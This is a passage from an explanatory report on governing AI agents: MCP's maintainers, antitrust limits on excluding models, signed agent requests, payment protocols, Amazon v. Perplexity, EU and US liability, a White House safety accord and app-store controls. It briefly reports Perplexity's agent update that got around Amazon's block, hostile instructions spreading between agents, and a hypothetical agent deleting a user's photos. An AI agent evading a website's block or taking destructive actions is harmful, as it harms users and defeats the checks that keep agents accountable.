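MCP's maintainers don't pay for their votes, but they come from much the same companies. Of the eight Core and Lead Maintainers, at least seven work for Anthropic, AWS, Google, Microsoft or OpenAI, according to Nalley, McDaniel, the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026) and Model Context Protocol's *January MCP Core Maintainer Update* (2026). At least three work for Anthropic.

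Civil society groups do belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, but few of them have much formal power. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, joined as a Silver member in February, according to the foundation's announcement. The Gates Foundation is a Gold member and shares one board seat with the other Gold members. Consumer Reports, which tests products for consumers, is listed by TechIntelPro as an Associate and has no vote. No civil society group sits on the Technical Committee.

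The evidence on whether speed wins over caution is mixed. The IETF published the defence that Lauber proposed in 2022, but Anthropic launched MCP without it in 2024, and MCP's users waited another 20 months for it. However, the maintainers haven't rushed to adopt new annotations, and they have approved safety rules that make products slightly less convenient. For example, *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025), which is now final, proposed that applications get a user's explicit consent before a one-click installation runs any command on their computer.

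Every MCP proposal must describe its effects on security, but the process has no separate safety reviewer who can block a proposal. The Core Maintainers judge proposals by their prototype, benefit, community support, and fit with the project's plans and design principles. How cautious the process is therefore depends heavily on a small group of people, most of whose employers benefit from wider use of agents.

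### When rivals agree to exclude a product

If the Platinum members decided that a competitor's model refused too few harmful requests, they might agree to block it from all their applications and gateways. This could keep one lenient provider from undermining the others' refusals. It could also remove a competitor, so competition law limits such agreements even when the companies want to prevent harm.

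In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because it amounted to arguing that competition itself was harmful.

*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) arose from a vote on an influential US electrical code. A manufacturer had proposed that the code permit its plastic tubing for wires. Makers of steel tubing argued that plastic was a fire hazard, and they recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court held that the steel makers' campaign was not immune from antitrust law.

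Standards bodies can adopt safety rules that some products fail. US courts generally weigh the benefits of such a rule against the harm to competition. A published test that any model could take, with independent assessors and a right of appeal, would be much easier to defend than a vote by eight companies to exclude a named rival. A 2004 law limits the damages that qualifying standards bodies may have to pay, but it doesn't protect participating companies. The European Commission's guidelines favour voluntary standards with open participation, transparent procedures and fair terms of use for everyone.

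Companies have more freedom when they act separately. Anthropic could decide on its own not to connect its applications to a tool it considers dangerous, although a company that dominates its market faces stricter limits. Providers can also warn each other about specific misuse and then make their own decisions. But if they agree to shut out a competitor, announcing the decision separately doesn't make the agreement lawful. A legislature could require every application to reject a dangerous model, so that the companies wouldn't have to agree on it among themselves.

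## Checks by websites, payment networks and identity systems

An airline, bank or online shop can decide which agents to serve without an agreement among model providers and without knowing which model an agent runs on. If an airline limits each customer to four tickets, the limit holds whether the customer uses an agent on Claude, an agent on an open-weight model or no agent at all. However, the airline has to recognise agents before it can apply special rules to them.

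### Recognising an agent

Every browser sends its name when it requests a web page, but nobody verifies the name. In a letter, Amazon (2025) accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising its shopping agent as Google Chrome.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) identifies weaknesses in the other common methods. Network addresses change, and several people can share one. CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to stop automated visitors, are unreliable. A site can also restrict visitors who click faster than a person could, but an agent can avoid this by slowing down.

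A site can use a login to identify the responsible customer, then limit that customer's orders or close the account. But if the agent uses the customer's password, the site may not be able to tell whether the customer or the agent placed an order.

### One signed request

A digital signature is better evidence of who sent a request. It requires two matching keys. The agent's operator signs with a private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. HTTP Message Signatures, a standard that the IETF published in 2024, defines how to sign a web request. Suppose the travel company's agent wants to look up fares on an airline's website:

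1. The travel company creates the two keys and publishes the public one at a web address it controls.
2. The agent's software prepares the request and signs selected parts of it, such as the airline's domain, the current time and an expiry time a few minutes later.
3. The software sends the request with the signature, an identifier for the key and the address where the airline can find the public key.
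4. The airline, or a security company that filters its traffic, fetches the public key and checks the signature. The check fails if anyone has altered a signed part.
5. The airline looks up the travel company in its own records and decides what to allow. It might permit 100 searches an hour, require the traveller to log in before booking, or block the agent.

The model never handles the private key, so the signature works the same way after the operator changes models, and the airline can't tell from it which model is in use.

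A valid signature shows only that whoever signed the request had the key, and that could be a thief or a dishonest operator. Someone could also copy a signed request and send it again before it expires, unless it contains a one-time number that the airline checks.

The airline can infer very little from a missing signature, because people's browsers don't normally sign requests either. A site can therefore use signatures to admit agents it trusts, but not to detect an agent pretending to be a person. Chan and colleagues note that a service used only by agents could demand identification from every visitor, but that this would be harder for a service also used by ordinary software.

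Some companies began using signed requests before the IETF's Web Bot Auth group had finished its standard. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, began recognising signed agents in August 2025, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent was among the first. But Muse, the assistant that Meta launched in September 2026, doesn't identify itself when it browses Amazon's shop, according to a complaint by Amazon reported in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026).

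### Delegated authority

Chan and colleagues use the term identity binding for connecting an agent to a person or company that can answer for it. Someone verifies the person's identity and then links it to the agent or its actions. Chan and colleagues compare this to a car's number plate, which lets the authorities find the driver through a register. The website doesn't need to learn the person's name, because a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only when necessary, such as for a criminal investigation.

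The website also needs to check what the user has allowed the agent to do. A user can delegate limited authority by giving the agent a token that covers certain actions and expires after a set time. OAuth, which MCP also uses for logins, issues tokens of this kind. But each token is for a particular service, so websites can't use it to link an agent's activity across several sites or to connect a helper agent to the agent that created it.

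*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes an identity card for agents that would cover more of this chain. The card would identify the agent's developer, code, operator and the setting it runs in, with a separate signature for each. An attacker who broke into the operator's systems then could not pass off different code as the original developer's.

The proposal also prevents authority from growing as one party passes it to the next:

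running agent's permissions ⊆ operator's permissions ⊆ developer's permissions

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. The same rule applies when an agent delegates. If the travel company's agent may spend €500 and gives a second agent €320 for the hotel, the second agent can pass on at most €320. A mistake in a later company's settings can't raise the limit, because the limit is part of the signed credential.

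InterSAGE is a design without performance tests. It relies on a trusted software core to protect the agent's key and sign a log of the agent's actions. A malicious operator with full control of the computer might be able to tamper with that core. Zou and colleagues compare InterSAGE with more than 50 related efforts, including Microsoft's AgentMesh.

No common standard has emerged. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Maintainer Roundtable at AGNTCon*, engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the software company Solo.io repeatedly called identity the biggest unresolved problem. Companies designed access controls for employees, who go through slow checks and then keep broad access, but agents need narrow permissions that a company can grant and withdraw quickly.

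### One hotel payment

Several companies introduced payment schemes for agents in 2025:

| Scheme | Introduced by | Main feature |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Pay | Mastercard, April | Card tokens for registered agents |
| x402 | Coinbase, May | Payments in digital currency as part of a web request |
| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Google, September | Signed records of what the user authorised |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | OpenAI and Stripe, September | Payment tokens limited to one seller and a maximum amount |
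| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa, with Cloudflare, October | Signed requests that let sellers recognise approved agents |

More than 60 organisations backed AP2 when Google announced it. That shows industry interest, but not how many purchases agents make through AP2.

Under AP2's original design, the travel company's agent could pay for the €320 hotel room in Copenhagen as follows:

1. The hotel's software sends the agent a signed offer with the room, dates and price.
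2. The traveller's phone displays the offer. The traveller approves it, and the phone signs the approval.
3. The agent passes the approval to the service that stores the traveller's card details, which supplies a token to use in place of the card number.
4. The hotel's payment processor sends the payment request to the card network and the traveller's bank, with a notice that an agent took part.
5. The bank accepts the payment, declines it or asks the traveller for further confirmation.

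If the agent changed the price to €420 after step 2, the approval would no longer match the offer. A traveller who didn't want to approve each purchase could sign an instruction in advance that sets a maximum price and other conditions.

The bank can also enforce a limit on total spending, which the travel company's example gateway rule lacked. If the traveller gave the agent a card with a €500 limit, the bank would decline the third of three €180 payments.

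After the payment, the hotel can refund the traveller if its terms allow. If the hotel never provides the room, the traveller can ask the bank for a chargeback, which returns the money through the card network. The signed approval is evidence in such a dispute. It could help the traveller by showing that the agent bought the wrong room, or help the hotel by showing that the traveller agreed to a non-refundable one. Payments in digital currency are usually harder to reverse, because no bank can take the money back from the seller.

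### What researchers proposed and what exists

In January 2025, Chan and colleagues proposed "agent infrastructure", meaning systems outside the agent that shape what it can do and help others respond when it causes harm. They argue that agents need this infrastructure as well as training to behave well, just as roads need traffic lights and speed cameras as well as trained drivers.

| Proposal | Purpose | Closest equivalent by late 2026 |
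|---|---|---|
| Identity binding | Connect an agent to a responsible person or company | Separate logins and payment accounts at each service |
| Certification | Let others check claims about an agent | Signed A2A cards, which show who signed but not whether the agent is safe |
| Agent ID | Recognise one running agent wherever it goes | Signed requests, which may identify only the operator |
| Agent channel | Separate agents' traffic from people's | MCP tool servers, and the draft WebMCP standard for web pages |
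| Incident reporting | Let people and agents report harm | Warnings exchanged between model providers |
| Rollback | Undo an agent's actions | Refunds and chargebacks |

Agent IDs could help investigate harmful jobs that someone divides among several agents. If every helper agent carried an ID linked to the original agent, investigators could connect the agents' activities even if each used a different provider's model. The websites involved would still have to keep records and share them.

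A separate channel for agents would let a website suspend them without shutting out people, for example if hostile instructions were spreading from one agent to another. Chan and colleagues suggested attracting agents to such channels with faster access and higher limits. They warned that doing so could be urgent because agents might soon be able to use ordinary web pages just as well. Shopping agents such as Perplexity's and Meta's now use ordinary pages, so websites have less to offer agents for using a separate channel.

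Certification works only if the certifier checks what it certifies. Chan and colleagues cite TrustARC, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. One study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it.

The proposals also differ in how many companies must adopt them before they are useful. A single bank can offer a way to undo payments that agents make through it, but an agent ID is of little use unless many websites recognise it.

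### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity tests whether a website can exclude an agent that its own customer has authorised. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser whose optional AI assistant can shop from inside a customer's Amazon account. In August 2025, Amazon asked Perplexity to have the assistant identify itself. According to Amazon, Perplexity refused, so Amazon blocked the assistant. Amazon alleges that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours to get around the block, as PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports.

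Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 a district court temporarily barred the assistant from customers' accounts, holding that it needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order before it took effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

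On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out the order. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the decision depended on how the assistant works. It takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Because only the customer's computer communicates with Amazon, the judges concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. They said an earlier case was different because a company's own systems had caused messages to be sent directly on Facebook.

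The court described the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make customers criminally liable for using agents. They found Amazon's evidence of harm weak and wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

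Amazon asked the court to rehear the case, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against dangerous agents, MLex (2026) reports. On 10 September the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The ruling is narrow. Hacking law might still apply to an agent that acts more independently, or to one whose maker's servers contact the website directly. The court also left open contract claims, and noted that Amazon could still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service.

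Amazon has since turned to contract law. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint, which also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The accusation could matter if it concerns how the assistant works. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), the judges relied on an account in which Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, and found it consistent with both companies' descriptions. The contract question is now before the district court.

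Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse on 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Customers who used Muse on Amazon saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated Amazon's conditions of use. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents too.

The Ninth Circuit did not order Amazon to admit any agent, so a website can still try to block one by technical means. But for now, Amazon cannot use hacking law against a company whose agent gets around the block through the customer's own computer. Amazon may still have remedies against customers, including closing their accounts. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published McCarthy's article, worries that people could face legal trouble if they don't check every website's terms before sending an agent there.

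### The costs of stronger checks

Websites that can block agents for safety reasons can also block them to protect sales, and Amazon's reasons for blocking Muse show how hard it can be to separate the two motives. Amazon says Muse appears to store customers' login details, which would be a security risk. Meta says it keeps the details in secure storage and the agent can't see them. Amazon also objects that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages.

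Identity checks can also take away anonymity from people who need it. Chan and colleagues mention whistleblowers and people at risk of having their private details published. Records of an agent's ID could reveal which services its user visits, and attackers could use this to choose targets. One partial solution is a credential that proves a real person is responsible without revealing who. Banks need to know who is sending money, but websites could require less identification for low-stakes uses such as checking the weather.

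Small developers may find it hard to get their agents accepted. Anyone can create a signing key in seconds, but a signature from an unknown developer gives a website little reason to trust the agent. If websites admit only agents on an approved list, a new developer must persuade each website or whichever company keeps the list. A student with a harmless agent on an open-weight model probably can't afford to negotiate or go to court, as a large company can.

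Websites can save work by leaving these decisions to a security company or a card network, but this gives a few intermediaries great power. If one of them wrongly rejects an agent, thousands of websites may turn it away at once. A government could also press an intermediary to exclude a lawful user. Published criteria, a right of appeal and a choice of certifiers would reduce these risks but make it slower to exclude a malicious agent, so an intermediary might need to suspend an agent first and hear the appeal afterwards.

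### Harm outside these checks

A website or bank can stop only the actions that pass through it. Like a gateway that handles only tool calls, it can't block harmful text. It also can't stop work that people finish on their own computers, such as the surveillance system in Mali and the weapons simulation in Yemen.

Attackers also look for services with weak checks. At the Agentic AI Foundation's panel, Idit Levine of Solo.io said she worried less about her own company's agents, which run in a sandbox, than about an unsupervised agent that a teenager might set loose on sensitive systems. Such an agent wouldn't need a signature to exploit a flaw in a server.

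Some harmful actions look ordinary even to a careful service. An agent with a stolen password may stay within the customer's usual spending limits. In a romance fraud, the victim may willingly log in and confirm the payment, so the bank would have to recognise the deception from the payment itself or what it knows about the recipient.

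## Legal responsibility when model, agent and tools come from different firms

If none of these checks stops a harmful or mistaken action, the law determines who pays for the damage. An agent has no money and no legal personality, so a person or a company must pay. If three firms supply the model, the harness and the tools, each can blame the other two, which makes it harder for the victim to know whom to pursue than if one firm had supplied everything.

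### A hotel room for the wrong month

Suppose the traveller asks the travel company's agent for a hotel in Copenhagen from Friday 5 March 2027. The model requests a room for 05/03/2027. Another company's tool server reads the month first, so it books a room for 3 May. The room costs €320 and is non-refundable. The agent asked the traveller to approve the payment, but the approval screen showed only the hotel's name and the price.

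Each of the three firms could have prevented the mistake. The model provider could have trained its model to write dates unambiguously. The tool server's operator could have stated its date format or rejected ambiguous dates. The travel company could have tested the model and the tool together and shown the dates on the approval screen.

The traveller's claim is against the travel company, which agreed to arrange the trip. In the EU, flights and a hotel sold together for one trip usually count as a package. The Package Travel Directive of 2015 makes a company that arranges a package liable for booking errors, unless the traveller caused them or they resulted from unavoidable and extraordinary circumstances. The company could argue that the traveller approved the payment, but the screen showed no dates, so the traveller could not have noticed the error there.

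The travel company can then try to recover the €320 from its suppliers. Its better claim is probably against the tool server's operator, especially if their contract promised accurate bookings. A claim against the model provider would be weak, because the model wrote the date the way most Europeans do and providers generally don't promise correct output.

Suppose the travel company had switched models the day before, and the old model always spelled out the month. The traveller's claim stays the same, because the company owed the same booking whichever model it used. The old model's provider is no longer involved. The travel company's claim against the tool server's operator gets weaker, since the operator can reply that the tool worked for months until the company switched models without testing the new one.

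The travel company also has to prove which model made the request, which may be impossible if its gateway's logs don't name the model.

### What providers' terms pass on

A user of the travel company's agent normally has no contract with the model provider, so providers hold the agent's operator responsible for what its users do. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard business terms both make the operator, as the customer, responsible for activity under its account and require it to follow the provider's usage policy.

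The policies have similar lists of forbidden uses, such as fraud and weapons development, but differ in how they treat important decisions about people:

| Company | Rule on important decisions |
|---|---|
| Anthropic (September 2025 policy) | A qualified professional must review consumer-facing output in fields such as law, health care, insurance and finance |
| OpenAI (October 2025 policy) | Customers may not automate high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review |
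| Google (December 2024 policy) | Customers may not automate decisions that materially harm people's rights in high-risk fields without human supervision |
| OpenRouter (gateway) | Customers must follow the terms of each model they use |

An operator must implement some of these rules itself. For example, Anthropic requires customer-facing agents to tell people they are dealing with AI. The operator must pass other rules on to its users, usually by writing the forbidden uses into its own terms.

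If a traveller uses the agent to write fraudulent messages, the model provider can suspend the travel company's account, and every other customer then loses the service. The travel company can ban the traveller or sue for breach of its own terms, but suing would rarely be worth the cost.

Compliance is harder when a gateway such as OpenRouter chooses the model for each request, because the travel company may not know in advance whose rules apply. The company could follow the strictest policy of any model it allows, or limit the gateway to models with similar terms.

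In the same contracts, Anthropic and OpenAI limit most claims to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, so an operator that has just switched providers can usually recover little from the new one. A travel company that had paid its old provider €2,000 a month could claim at most €24,000 from it. One day after switching, if it spends at the same rate, it could claim at most about €66 from the new provider. If the date error affected 500 travellers, the loss would be €160,000.

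*AI and accountability*, a 2025 guide from the law firm A&O Shearman, uses the term "squeezed middle" for the position of an operator that owes its customers more than its suppliers owe it. A large company may be able to negotiate better terms, but a small one usually has to accept the standard contract.

### How the EU AI Act divides duties

The EU's AI Act lets regulators fine companies, but it doesn't entitle the traveller to compensation. A court deciding a claim may still treat a breach of the Act as evidence of fault. The Act also determines what some of the firms must tell each other.

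The Act assigns duties by role, and one company can have several roles. A travel company that builds an agent and offers it under its own name is the provider of an AI system, even if it did not train any model. A company that uses an AI system for its work is a deployer.

| Role under the Act | Main duties | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model and inform companies that build on it; for the most powerful models, also assess and reduce serious risks | Since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
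| Provider of an AI system | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Provider of a high-risk AI system | Manage risks, test the system, keep technical records and allow for human oversight | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Deployer of a high-risk AI system | Follow the instructions, assign people to oversee the system and keep its logs | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

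*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, set the two dates when the rules for high-risk systems take effect. The earlier date covers sensitive uses such as screening job applicants, and the later one covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Both sets of rules were originally due sooner, but the technical standards that companies need were late. Only one of the planned standards had appeared by October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date.

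An ordinary travel-booking agent isn't high-risk, so the travel company's duties under the Act are light. They would grow if the company took on a high-risk provider's duties, which the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* says can happen in three ways:

- The company puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system.
- It changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

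For example, the travel company would become the provider of a high-risk system if it used a general-purpose assistant to rank applicants for jobs in its call centre.

Replacing a model could count as a substantial modification. The Act defines this as a change that the original provider didn't plan for in its assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Suppose the travel company buys a recruitment agent from a software firm that assessed it with three models. Switching among those three probably wouldn't make the travel company the provider, but switching to a fourth might. If it did, the travel company, rather than the software firm, would have to prove from that day on that the agent met the rules.

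Swapping the model could also end an exemption. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, and a new model may well be a significant change.

An operator doesn't become the provider of a model by switching to it, but might by fine-tuning it. A&O Shearman described the threshold for this as uncertain in February 2025. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that a company becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

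### What information must pass along the chain

The provider of a general-purpose model must already give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

Article 25 adds stronger duties for high-risk systems. If the travel company becomes the provider of someone else's system, the original provider must hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system can fail, and give access for testing. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly stating that its system may not be turned into a high-risk one. This gives suppliers a reason to prohibit high-risk uses, even if they expect some customers to ignore the prohibition.

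A separate duty requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each component supplier about the information, technical access and help the supplier will give. The July amendment added AI models to the list of components, which already included tools and services. It also let authorities fine companies that break either duty up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Smaller companies have a lower limit.

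These agreements make switching slower for a lawful business. If its gateway can send high-risk work to five models from five companies, it needs a separate agreement with each. Someone who publishes a tool server under a free, open-source licence is exempt, but the developer of a general-purpose model isn't, even if the model has the same licence. A company that builds a high-risk agent on a downloaded open-weight model therefore seems to need an agreement with a developer who may not know that the company exists.

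Article 25 does not apply yet, because the amendment postponed it along with other high-risk rules. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a report from a Brussels research centre, notes that real supply chains are often more complex and changeable than the roles defined in the Act. An agent that switches models several times in one task is a clear example.

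The choice of supplier also affects which regulator is in charge. If the same company or corporate group makes both the model and the agent, the Commission's AI Office generally supervises the agent. A travel company that builds its own agent on another firm's model normally answers to a national authority.

### Product liability for software in the EU

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, gives victims a right to compensation. It covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product whether the customer downloads it or uses it online.

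The victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. They can also ease the burden of proof when technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, which would help a victim who can't examine the model.

However, the directive wouldn't refund the €320. It covers death, injury, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and loss of data that isn't used for professional purposes. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, and companies can't claim under it.

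Suppose instead that the agent deleted family photographs from the traveller's online storage while filing the booking confirmation. The traveller could claim against the travel company, as the agent's manufacturer, for the cost of restoring them. If a defect in the model or the tool made the agent defective, the traveller could also claim against the company that supplied that component. When several companies are liable, the victim can recover the full amount from any one of them, and no contract can remove that right.

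If the travel company had changed models the day before, it would still be liable for the agent. The new model's supplier might share that liability, but the old model's supplier would have provided no part of the defective product. A volunteer who develops free, open-source software outside any business is exempt. A company that builds such software into a commercial agent is still liable for the software's defects, so if the travel company switched to a volunteer's model, it would have nobody to share the cost with.

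### The position in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, so most disputes would depend on contracts, tort law (the rules on compensation for wrongs such as negligence) and state statutes.

Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a contract even if no person reviewed its actions. The travel company therefore couldn't cancel a booking merely by showing that no employee knew about it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal similarly made Air Canada compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

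Negligence depends on whether a company took reasonable care. Some US courts use a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge, under which a company is careless if it skips a precaution and

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose a US travel company makes 10,000 bookings a month, and a new model would cause one extra error per 1,000 bookings, each costing $320. The expected monthly loss is 10 × $320, or $3,200. If a $1,000 test would have caught the problem, the company was careless to skip it. The same test might not be worth running for a company with 1,000 bookings a month, whose expected loss is only $320.

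However, many states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, especially between businesses that could have dealt with the risk by contract. A travel company that lost money through a bad model or tool might therefore have to rely on its suppliers' terms.

Courts have begun to consider claims against suppliers when the harm is more serious. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a teenager's suicide to proceed against Character Technologies, which makes companion chatbots. The judge also allowed a claim against Google as the alleged supplier of a component. The companies later agreed to settle, so the case set no firm rule. In 2024 a federal judge in California let a job applicant sue Workday for discrimination on the theory that its screening software acted as the employers' agent.

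Since January 2026, a company sued in California over harm from AI it developed, modified or used can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that another firm was at fault or that the harm was unforeseeable. Utah has a similar rule for breaches of consumer protection law. California also requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but the state's attorney general, not the people harmed, enforces those duties.

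### What the White House accord asks

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. The Free Press Journal's *Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and check whether they act as intended. An internal team is to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator is to check them independently, and a board committee is to oversee the results.

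The accord gave no dates, but the companies agreed on some in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

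These promises apply to companies that train and deploy frontier models, the most advanced ones. They don't cover a travel company that runs an agent on someone else's model, or the company that runs the agent's booking tool. Microsoft and Amazon, which sell access to many models, attended the meeting but didn't sign the accord, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*.

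An operator that switches from a signatory's model to a non-signatory's may lose whatever protection the audits provide. Even when the provider is a signatory, an audit of its controls wouldn't show how the model behaves in the operator's harness, and the harness can greatly affect the model's safety.

The audits may also vary in quality. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a provider's controls and then approve them, or agree to examine only a few. The gap is real, although Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter requirements.

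The accord creates no right to sue, though a victim's lawyer might use an audit report to show that a provider knew about a defect. The accord does raise the possibility of turning its steps into law later (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

### Who should pay

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should often place the cost on whoever can avoid the accident most cheaply. For everyday mistakes by agents, that is usually the operator, which knows what the agent is for, chooses the model and tools, and can set spending limits or require approval. In the Copenhagen case, adding the dates to a screen would have cost the travel company almost nothing. Operator liability also still applies when the agent switches models, because the victim can always pursue the company that ran the agent.

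The main objection to holding operators liable for faults in a provider's model is that they can't inspect or repair it. A small travel company can run tests, but it may never find a rare fault, and it may go bankrupt before compensating everyone harmed. If operators pay for every fault, the provider also has less reason to fix the model.

Provider liability would address that weakness. A model provider has far more money and expertise than most operators, and by fixing a model once, it can protect the customers of thousands of operators. The provider may also have seen a fault elsewhere before any single operator could recognise it.

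A model provider often doesn't know how an operator uses its model, and it can't correct a bad approval screen or a badly documented tool. If it had to pay for every loss, it might forbid useful work or charge careful operators for the mistakes of careless ones. Operators might then move to open-weight models whose developers are abroad or have no money. That would leave victims worse off unless the operator was also liable.

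Sharing liability avoids some of these problems. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides duties among model providers, fine-tuners, companies that integrate models, and deployers, using principles that include control, foreseeability and benefit. Under those principles, a court might make the travel company pay €224 of the €320 (70%), the tool server's operator €80 (25%) and the model provider €16 (5%).

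The traveller shouldn't have to pursue three companies, one of them for €16. Under joint liability, the traveller could collect the full €320 from the travel company, which could then claim a total of €96 from the other two. This would work only if the law stopped suppliers from using standard contracts to escape their shares. The companies would also need records of which model and tool version handled each step.

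Compulsory insurance could cover operators that can't afford to pay damages. Insurers could charge less to operators that test each new model before using it, which would reward care without tying anyone to one provider. But an operator who hides their identity and buys no insurance would avoid both paying premiums and being sued, as would many offenders who use stolen keys and false accounts.

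## App stores and enforcement by a platform's owner

Courts and insurers can do little about an operator they can't identify. Apple and Google faced a similar problem with app developers, but they could deal with it because each controls an operating system, the software that runs every other program on the phone. Apple can require developers to prove who they are before an iPhone will run their apps. No company has that much control over AI agents, but phones provide more than 15 years of evidence about what such control achieves and how companies use it.

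### How the controls fit together

Suppose the travel company wants to offer an iPhone app. Apple's *App code signing process in iOS, iPadOS, tvOS, visionOS, and watchOS* explains that Apple verifies the company's real-world identity before issuing a certificate, which the company uses to sign the app's code. Apple reviews the app before listing it in the App Store. When a traveller opens the app, the phone checks the signature on the code as it loads into memory, according to Apple's *Intro to app security for iOS and iPadOS*.

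The operating system blocks the app from reading the traveller's location or photographs until the traveller agrees. If the app turns out to be fraudulent, Apple can remove it from the store and close the developer's account.

Each control makes up for a weakness in another. Without signing, a developer could submit one program for review and distribute a different one. Without identity checks, a banned developer could quickly open a new account. Permissions limit the damage when reviewers approve a bad app.

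As with a registry, removing an app from the store doesn't affect installed copies, so Apple and Google can also disable some apps remotely. In January 2019, Facebook was paying people aged 13 to 35 up to $20 a month to install an app that tracked how they used their phones and the web. It distributed the app through Apple's programme for employee-only software, which bypasses the App Store. Apple revoked Facebook's certificate for the programme, and all of Facebook's internal iPhone apps stopped working (Fortune, 2019). Apple blocked Google's internal apps the same week over a similar data-collecting app, and restored both companies' access within days (Meyer, 2019, *Apple Makes Nice With Google and Facebook*).

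Apple could disable Facebook's tracking app, which hadn't come from the App Store, because Apple controls the operating system. Signing, permissions and identity checks also depend on that control. Review and removal depend most on the store being the only source of apps, because a rejected developer could otherwise offer the same app on a website. In most countries, ordinary iPhone users can get apps only from the App Store, but the Digital Markets Act requires Apple to allow other sources in the EU.

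Mac users can install software from websites, but Apple's *App code signing process in macOS* says that, by default, such software must carry a developer's signature and pass a security check called notarisation. This check is less reliable than a full review. MacRumors' *Apple's Notarization Process Repeatedly Approved Malware for Mac* (2020) describes at least two occasions when Apple approved malware, in one case disguised as an Adobe Flash installer. On Android phones, Google scans every app daily, wherever it came from. Google's *On-device protections* explains that the scanner removes the most harmful apps and disables less harmful ones, which the user can turn back on.

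### What Apple and Google report

The latest official figures are for 2025 and come from Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) and Google (2026).

| In 2025 | Apple | Google |
|---|---|---|
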